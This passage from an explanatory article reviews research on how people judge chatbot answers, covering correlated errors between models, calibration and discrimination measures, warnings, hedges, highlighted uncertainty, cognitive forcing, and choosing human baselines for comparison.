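| 60% | 860 | 60 | 80 | 6.5% | 50% |

Disagreement between two chatbots is always informative, because it means the first answer has about an even chance of being wrong. How much their agreement should reassure a user depends on how often they make the same errors. For the traveller with the £800 trip, checking the government website after two chatbots agree is worth about £1.80 if their errors are independent, slightly less than the £2 it costs. If the second chatbot repeats 60% of the first one's errors, the check is worth £47.

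Choosing a model from a different company helps only a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 more recent models. Majority votes among five models were wrong on 12.7% of questions. Choosing five equally capable models whose writing differed more in structure reduced this to 11.4%.

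How often chatbots make the same error also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions, but to none of 530 mathematics questions. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly). The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so asking three chatbots for a forecast is a poor substitute for asking three people.

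Some errors that models seem to share may not be errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the final human verdicts. But the two human raters had scored about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences, so some cases were probably open to interpretation.

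In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but this effect was statistically significant only when the first chatbot had been right. The second AI may have helped people accept right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. People also chose for themselves whether to consult one. Those who generally did so were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they did so more than usual. Their accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who asks a second AI, rather than the effect of asking.

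Users who check an answer with a second chatbot should ask it the original question without including the first chatbot's answer. A chatbot asked "Is it true that my passport is valid?" may simply agree, so a better question is "What are the passport rules for this country?", which makes it produce its own answer. If both chatbots search the web, it also helps to check whether they cite the same page.

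### Asking an expert

An expert can catch errors that the other checks miss, especially when the user has asked the wrong question or left out something important. A tax adviser may ask whether the user lived abroad last year, a question that checking the chatbot's claims would not raise. One of the researchers in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues gave up on a chatbot's wordy explanation and decided to ask a professor.

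Experts are expensive, so it usually makes sense to try cheaper checks first. Suppose a chatbot's answer about inheritance tax has a 10% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost £5,000, and an adviser who would catch 95% of errors charges £200. Going straight to the adviser would save an expected 0.1 × 0.95 × £5,000 = £475 before the fee. But suppose the user first reads the official guidance, which would reveal 80% of errors, and finds no problem. The chance of error falls to 2/92, or about 2.2%, and the adviser's check is then worth only about £103, less than the fee. This assumes that the user can tell whether the guidance covers their case. If they can't, that is the question to ask the adviser.

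## Measuring whether trust matches accuracy

A user who is 80% sure of every answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time has the right amount of trust overall but can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore measure calibration (whether trust matches accuracy overall) separately from discrimination (whether users trust right answers more than wrong ones).

### Measuring confidence

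The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher asks people how likely each answer is to be right, sorts the answers into bins by that confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose people rate 100 answers. They are 90% confident in 60 of them, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 55% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so average confidence minus accuracy is also worth reporting. In this example, the difference is 78% − 64%, so people are overconfident by 14 percentage points.

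For discrimination, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of right answers a person would accept against the share of wrong ones, as the confidence they require before accepting an answer falls. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count how often the right one got more confidence:

AUC = (pairs where the right answer got more confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

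An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Someone who assigned 64% confidence to each of the 100 answers in the example above would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.

Even an AUC well above chance can be of limited use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

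The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A rating of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 models' stated confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The score also suits studies that pay participants for good ratings, because participants can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

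### Measuring acceptance

Many studies record only whether people accept an answer. The basic measures are then:

- overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

A warning that makes people suspicious of everything will lower the first rate and raise the second. To find out whether people have also become better at telling answers apart, researchers can borrow from signal detection theory, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond AI advice*. Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong ones. Then:

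- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. c is negative when people lean towards accepting answers and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

Separating sensitivity (d′) from bias (c) can change how one reads a result. Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against an answer were the only kind of explanation that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But their acceptance rates give a d′ of 0.54 for two-sided arguments, 0.57 for the model's full reasoning and 0.16 for the answer alone, so the full reasoning helped about as much as the two-sided arguments. People who saw the full reasoning were also more biased towards accepting answers, right or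 wrong (c of −0.39, against −0.19 for two-sided arguments).

These figures pool everyone in a group. For one person who saw four wrong answers and accepted all of them, F is 100% and z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With so few answers, though, the correction has a large effect on d′, so it's better to show each person more answers.

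Acceptance also doesn't prove influence. Someone who already knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia will agree with a chatbot that gives the same answer. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, one can't infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the AI's. Researchers can ask for a first answer, show the AI's, and look only at the disagreements. Two measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, then apply:

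- relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Berger and colleagues put the first at 34% and the second at 80% across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People mostly stuck with their own answer whether or not it was right. Few of these tasks resemble asking a chatbot a question, and chatbot users often have no answer of their own before they ask.

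### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Researchers can also compare a reader's confidence with the model's own. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini on short-answer trivia questions.

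For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. They treated the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they let the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" relative to "false" as its confidence.

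In the first experiment, 122 people rated 40 answers each. They saw the question and the model's ordinary explanation of its answer, but not the model's confidence. They then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUC | PaLM 2: ECE | PaLM 2: AUC | GPT-4o mini: ECE | GPT-4o mini: AUC |
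|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Readers', wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

The researchers call the difference in ECE between the model and its readers the calibration gap. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap, the same difference in AUC, was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. So readers of GPT-4o mini were nearly as well calibrated as the model but bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have put more confidence in the right one only about 59% of the time.

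In the second experiment, 179 other people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. More certain wording and longer explanations both raised their confidence in the answers. Longer explanations didn't help them judge which answers were correct, since the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

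The researchers spread the three wordings evenly across questions, although their university describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence (UC Irvine, 2025). They later simulated a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" 65–75%, and "sure" anything higher.

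In this simulation, the calibration gap shrank by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, and readers of GPT-4o mini were better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, roughly half the improvement from the best cut-offs. That average includes some poor cut-offs, so cut-offs chosen sensibly in advance might do better.

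People in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, though in daily life the doubt might prompt them to look it up.

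There seems to be no direct replication with current models. Palod and colleagues also found that people are poor at judging answers they can't check, but they didn't measure the model's confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) supports another part of the argument. It found that on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence models expressed in words, and the percentages models stated were the worst calibrated. Companies often don't give outsiders access to the token probabilities of their best models, which makes the original study hard to repeat. The gaps for today's chatbots could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

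### Why the share of wrong answers matters

Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence evenly, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A person whose confidence in its answers averaged 85% would have trusted it the right amount on the larger set, but would have looked overconfident by 22 percentage points in the experiment.

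The share of wrong answers has an even larger effect on whether people's judgement seems to help. Suppose that users accept 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and that they judge 200 answers:

| | 10% of answers wrong | 50% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 171 of 180 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 of 20 | 30 of 100 |
| Judgements that are correct | 177 (88.5%) | 125 (62.5%) |
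| Correct if users accept everything | 180 (90%) | 100 (50%) |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 14 of 185 (8%) | 70 of 165 (42%) |

The users are equally skilled in both columns, with a d′ of 1.12. When half the answers are wrong, their judgement is much better than accepting everything. When a tenth are wrong, it is slightly worse, because they catch 6 errors but reject 9 right answers. The two strategies break even when one answer in seven is wrong. These comparisons count both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the users' judgement is better than accepting everything even when only a tenth of the answers are wrong.

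A study in which half the answers are wrong can therefore make a skill look valuable when it would do little good, or some harm, in daily use. It can also make people look reckless, since 42% of the answers they accept are wrong. Palod and colleagues had good reason to plant so many errors. If the AI is nearly always right, people who trust everything do well, and every kind of explanation appears to work. A lower error rate would also require more questions. At 5%, showing each person 20 wrong answers would take 400 questions.

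Researchers can get around part of the problem by reporting H and F separately. Anyone can then work out the share of correct judgements for their own error rate, e:

share correct = (1 − e) × H + e × (1 − F)

But this assumes that people behave the same way whether errors are common or rare, and they may not. A user who has read fifty answers carefully and found no errors may start to read less carefully. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around any shape it identified as a T. Sometimes it boxed the wrong shape in an image that had no T. People could notice this error just by looking inside the box, but they noticed it less often when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time. The evidence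 is limited, since each person in the 95% group saw only two errors of this kind in 120 images, and a later experiment with accuracies of 70–90% found only a trend that was not statistically significant.

Physicians show a pattern similar to the first column of the table. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by always following its advice. The researchers then cut the AI's accuracy to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI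 had become less reliable.

People can miss rare errors and still rely on a good system too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis showing that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants.

### Other choices in designing a study

Researchers can plant errors or use those a model makes by itself. Matzen and colleagues simulated their AI because a real one tends to fail on particular images, which would make it impossible to tell whether people had trouble with the AI's error or with the image. Planted errors avoid this problem but may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The self-contradictory explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues gave readers a clue that natural errors might not. Natural errors are more realistic, but they cluster on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration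 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' overconfidence also grew with difficulty. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. A set of unusually hard questions will therefore exaggerate how overconfident a model is in ordinary use.

Participants also need a reason to care. Matzen and colleagues paid a flat $2 in their first experiment and had to exclude 21 people who clicked more or less at random. Palod and colleagues paid a bonus that discouraged people from accepting or rejecting everything without reading, but the bonus was the same for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one. A study about medicines could instead deduct more for accepting a wrong answer, which would be closer to the real stakes.

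People's self-reports can differ sharply from their behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the explanations helped a lot. The physicians' average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 as the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 0%.

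Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice helps to show how much the advice influences them, but it can also change how they respond to it. Half of the participants in the heart-sound study classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers expected this to help participants resist bad advice, but it did not improve their results overall. When the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

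Whether to let participants look things up depends on what the researcher wants to know. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers, so their study, like the one by Palod and colleagues, measures what people can tell from an answer alone. Such studies can't show how often a person at home would accept the same answer, because that person could open a search engine. To study both, a researcher could give web access to a randomly chosen half of the participants and record what they open.

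When participants have web access, researchers can also observe the doubt and checking that, as Blanchard and colleagues note, they often only infer from reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded clicks on links and web searches as well as agreement and confidence. A fuller study would record, for every answer, which claims the person doubts, which sources they open, whether they find the error, and what they finally decide. Asking about doubt may make people suspicious, so researchers should ask only half the participants about it and see whether the other half check less.

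## Presenting answers so that people judge them better

A designer who wants people to catch more wrong answers can add a warning, hedge the wording, show a confidence score, highlight doubtful words, describe where the chatbot tends to fail, or make people think before they see the answer. Researchers have tested all of these, and several made people reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

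### General warnings

The simplest option is a line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases that could fit either of two diagnoses, students chose one diagnosis and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when the feedback carried the standard warning and 15.3% when it didn't.

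The title claims more than this experiment can show. Both diagnoses were defensible, so there was no clearly wrong advice to resist. Students already ignored ChatGPT about 85% of the time, which left little room for a warning to make them ignore it more. The result is also too imprecise to rule out that a warning halves the odds of a change or doubles them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got better results with a warning. About 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a one-sentence reminder to verify it or with highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. Another group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

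The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice contradicted their first answer, per 100 pieces of right advice and per 100 pieces of wrong advice.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 34 | 56 | 44 | 110 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71 | 29 | 44 | 56 | 127 |
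| Doubtful words highlighted | 52 | 48 | 38 | 62 | 114 |
| Final answer left out | 58 | 42 | 37 | 63 | 121 |

Highlighting led people to accept 18 fewer pieces of wrong advice, but also to reject 14 more pieces of right advice. It would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. If only a tenth of the advice were wrong, as is more likely in daily use, people would make about 64 good decisions in 100 with plain advice and 53 with highlighting.

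The reminder was the only change that reduced both kinds of mistake, and the only one that improved the balance between them by a statistically significant amount. That is encouraging for a change so easy to make, but each row is based on fewer than 200 decisions about two questions, and the reminder did not clearly improve decisions about the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

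Blanchard and colleagues reviewed such studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

### Hedged answers

Unlike a general warning, a hedge can single out particular answers. An experiment from September 2023, now mainly of historical interest, tested two kinds of hedge. Researchers at an American technology company gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The table shows how often people's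 final answers were correct.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

Overall, people who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 68%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no hedges. People without AI got 74%, because they weren't exposed to its wrong answers and nearly always searched the web.

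The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. They helped because so many answers were wrong. Going by the table, a random first-person hedge lowers accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and raises it by 8 when the AI is wrong, so it helps overall only if more than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. An impersonal hedge helps only if over 40% are wrong. These estimates are rough, but a chatbot that is right nine times in ten would probably reduce accuracy by hedging at random.

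First-person hedges prompted somewhat more checking. People reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which may discourage companies from adding them. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that source checking rose from 30% to 70% when answers began with "I'm not sure", but they had only six participants.

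Wording can have a much larger effect when people choose between accepting an answer and looking it up. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), another older study, 4% of people relied on a trivia answer when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Calling an answer "certain" when it shouldn't be can therefore do more harm than leaving out hedges altogether.

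Hedging is honest only if the model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges 200. If it hedges at random, about 20 of the hedged answers are wrong, the same 10% rate as among the unhedged ones. If its confidence is informative, 60 of the hedged answers might be wrong. A hedged answer then has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one has a 5% chance (40 in 800). The reader sees the same number of hedges but now knows which answers most need checking. Steyvers and colleagues found the same benefit when they simulated wording that matched a model's confidence. Scoring that rewards abstention would give companies more reason to train models to hedge this way.

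### What "likely" means to a model and to a reader

Current models' confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to whether their answers are right, and some of the information is lost when they express it in words. Terranova and colleagues found that verbal hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages, and that models were better calibrated in English than in the six other languages tested. Post-training improved the calibration of the confidence that models express but worsened that of their token probabilities, so chatbots may be learning to hedge more sensibly even as their internal signal degrades.

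Readers then have to interpret the hedge. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language to give a lower and an upper limit for how confident an AI seemed in each of 80 hedged answers. English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide, and Hindi speakers' averaged 29. Japanese speakers read highly confident phrases as less confident than speakers of the other languages did. A company that translates its English hedges word for word may therefore change how confident its AI seems to readers.

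Models and people also use the same word for different levels of certainty. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the percentages people assign to 115 expressions, from "impossible" (0%) through "tossup" (50%) to "definite" (99%), and used them to interpret the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The hedges predicted whether an answer was right better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics. The models often used words like "possible" when they were more certain than a person using the same word would be.

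*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) similarly found that models, when asked what words like "unlikely" mean, ranked them much as people do but gave both positive and negative expressions higher probabilities. A reader who takes "unlikely" in its ordinary sense may therefore think a claim is less probable than the model's interpretation of the word implies.

Duan and colleagues suggest using a model's past answers to learn how often it is right when it uses each expression. A company could then replace the model's "possible" with whatever phrase conveys that frequency to readers. It would have to repeat this for each new model, and probably for each language.

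### Scores and highlighted words

A numerical confidence score is less vague than words, but it applies to the whole answer, and a long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many safe ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when generating them.

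None of the three made people more accurate. The single score did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, though it made them less sure of their own answers. The shaded words raised agreement from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%), so the shading seems to have made people trust the AI more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

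In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting had the opposite effect and made people more suspicious. Perhaps people who have already committed to an answer treat red words as a reason to keep their own answer, while people who haven't committed assume the unmarked words are safe. Both studies also highlighted the wrong kind of uncertainty, which was about the next word rather than the fact. A model may be uncertain whether to write "large" or "big" but certain of the fact, and it can assign a high probability to a false date.

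When people saw the diagram of reasoning steps, they clicked links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information. The diagram was meant to show people what to check, but they may have come away thinking they had already checked it.

### Describing where the system fails

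A company can also tell users which kinds of questions its system gets wrong. The main experiment on this, in Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), predates today's chatbots and used simulated image and text classifiers. In it, 225 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some with an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and some with the same AI plus descriptions of its weaknesses. The descriptions appeared on 10 of the 30 items, which came from two groups where the AI was right only 40% or 20% of the time. Each description gave the AI's accuracy for that group or named the two classes it often confused.

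On the reviews and the birds, people with the descriptions did better than people working alone. They did not do better on the satellite images, which people already labelled well by themselves. On all three tasks, their overall performance was not significantly better than that of people who had the AI without descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues write in their review that the descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three domains, which overstates these results.

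Descriptions of the AI's errors helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart without help, but they accepted the AI's wrong answers unless a description warned them. With reviews that had more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time. People who read the description could have done well by reversing the AI's verdict on these reviews, but they did no better than people without descriptions. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong seems to help most when people can see for themselves what the right one is.

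Chatbot users often can't tell what the right answer is, so a description of a chatbot's failures should also include where to find it. For example, a voter might see this: "This chatbot often gives out-of-date election deadlines; your county's website has the current ones." Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such descriptions short and reserving them for common or serious failures, since people stop reading constant alerts.

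### Making people think first

Designers can also slow people down, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence score. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

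When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. People who used one of the three forcing designs chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm.

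Across all questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Those averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing reduced people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs also seemed more complex to use, and people who liked a design more tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong. A company that picks designs by user satisfaction may therefore reject the ones that best protect users from the AI's errors.

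Newer results are no more encouraging. Bo and colleagues also forced people to think, by leaving out the final answer. On the jar task, this cut the share of people who moved towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. It nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first guess. Physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study got no overall benefit from answering first. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) lists underreliance and extra mental effort among the known drawbacks of forcing people to think. The effort might be worthwhile when the question is about a drug dose, but few people would accept a 30-second wait for a recipe.

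### Who should carry the burden

If a chatbot warns people that it makes mistakes and someone still acts on a wrong answer, it isn't obvious whether the user or the company should have prevented that. The case for putting the burden on users is that only they know what is at stake. One person may ask about a film's running time out of curiosity, while another needs to know whether they can catch the last train home. Companies also can't review millions of answers by hand, and checking is part of the job for professionals such as lawyers.

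But a general warning makes users responsible for checking answers without showing them which ones to check. If 5% of answers are wrong, someone who takes the warning literally must check 20 answers, on average, to find one error. The company can test thousands of questions and learn that the errors cluster in, say, answers about recently changed rules. The organisation that posts the warning also advertises the product, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable suppresses the doubt the warning is meant to raise.

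Training users doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Companies can reply that they can't always fix the failures they know about. Cabrera and colleagues note that developers who repair one weakness in a model often cause another, and they see this as a reason to tell users about the weaknesses that remain. A company that tests only the model also doesn't know how often its users end up with the wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 members of the public in which three models working alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9%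 of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

It seems fairest for the company and the user each to do the part they can do easily. The company can measure errors by topic, test its warnings and hedges on real users, and publish both results. The user can then check the few answers that are important and of a kind the chatbot often gets wrong. A company that has published nothing more specific than "can make mistakes" has little reason to blame a user who didn't know which answer to check.

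## Choosing which humans to compare with

A chatbot's error rate is easier to judge next to the error rate of whatever its users would otherwise rely on. A claim that an AI is better than humans may not provide that comparison, because it usually leaves out which people took the test, how much time and help they had, what the questions were and how the researchers scored the answers. Any of these choices can change whether the AI does better than the humans.

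### One AI and four human baselines

Suppose researchers ask an AI and four kinds of people the same 1,000 questions about renting a home. Each kind provides a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as the AI. The researchers call an error severe if acting on it could make a tenant lose their home or a month's rent. The figures are invented.

| Who answers | Right | "I don't know" | Minor errors | Severe errors |
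|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 900 (90%) | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Average adult, from memory | 620 (62%) | 150 | 180 | 50 |
| Average adult with web search | 880 (88%) | 40 | 68 | 12 |
| Housing specialist | 930 (93%) | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Panel of three specialists | 960 (96%) | 15 | 22 | 3 |

For a tenant who would otherwise search the web, the relevant figures are 90% and 88%. The AI's maker could truthfully say that the AI beats the average adult by 28 percentage points, and a housing charity could say, just as truthfully, that it is worse than a specialist, but neither comparison helps that tenant.

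Even then, the winner depends on what one counts. The AI gives more right answers, but it makes 30 severe errors and the adult with search makes 12. The AI also gives more wrong answers (90 against 80), because the adult says "I don't know" more often. If each wrong answer loses three points, which suits a confidence threshold of 75%, the AI scores 900 − 270 = 630 and the adult scores 880 − 240 = 640. Even if "I don't know" harms a tenant as much as a minor error does, the adult with search does less harm overall as long as a severe error is at least 2.2 times as bad as a minor one.

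The AI's lead in accuracy could also be due to chance. With 1,000 questions each, and assuming the answers are independent, the margin of error on the two-point difference is nearly three points. The difference in severe errors is 1.8 points with a margin of about 1.3, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

An average can also mislead an individual tenant. An 88% human average could come from a group in which two thirds of people score 94% and the rest score 76%. The better searchers would do worse by switching to an AI that scores 90%. The AI's score also doesn't show how consistent its answers are. Researchers can measure that by repeating every question, as Kelly and colleagues did.

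### Which people

The comparison group should match the decision. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a helpline needs the helpline's error rate. An employer who wants to replace the helpline's staff needs to know how those staff perform on a normal working day. A regulator deciding whether an AI may give advice unsupervised would more reasonably compare it with qualified specialists, or with a panel if specialists usually check each other's work.

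Comparisons with the best person in a group need care, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose 100 equally good searchers, each with an 88% chance of getting any question right, take a test of 100 questions. The best of them will typically score about 95%, but will probably score about 88% on the next test. Using a panel's majority vote also raises the human baseline, because the vote cancels out some of the members' separate mistakes. A company can therefore make its AI look better by comparing it with the members' average score instead of their majority vote.

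### A percentile for each ability

Some researchers want to compare AI with people in general, and for them no single alternative source is the obvious choice. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a protocol developed at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They divide thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The protocol then has three stages:

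1. The AI does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, independently checked, and varied in format and difficulty.
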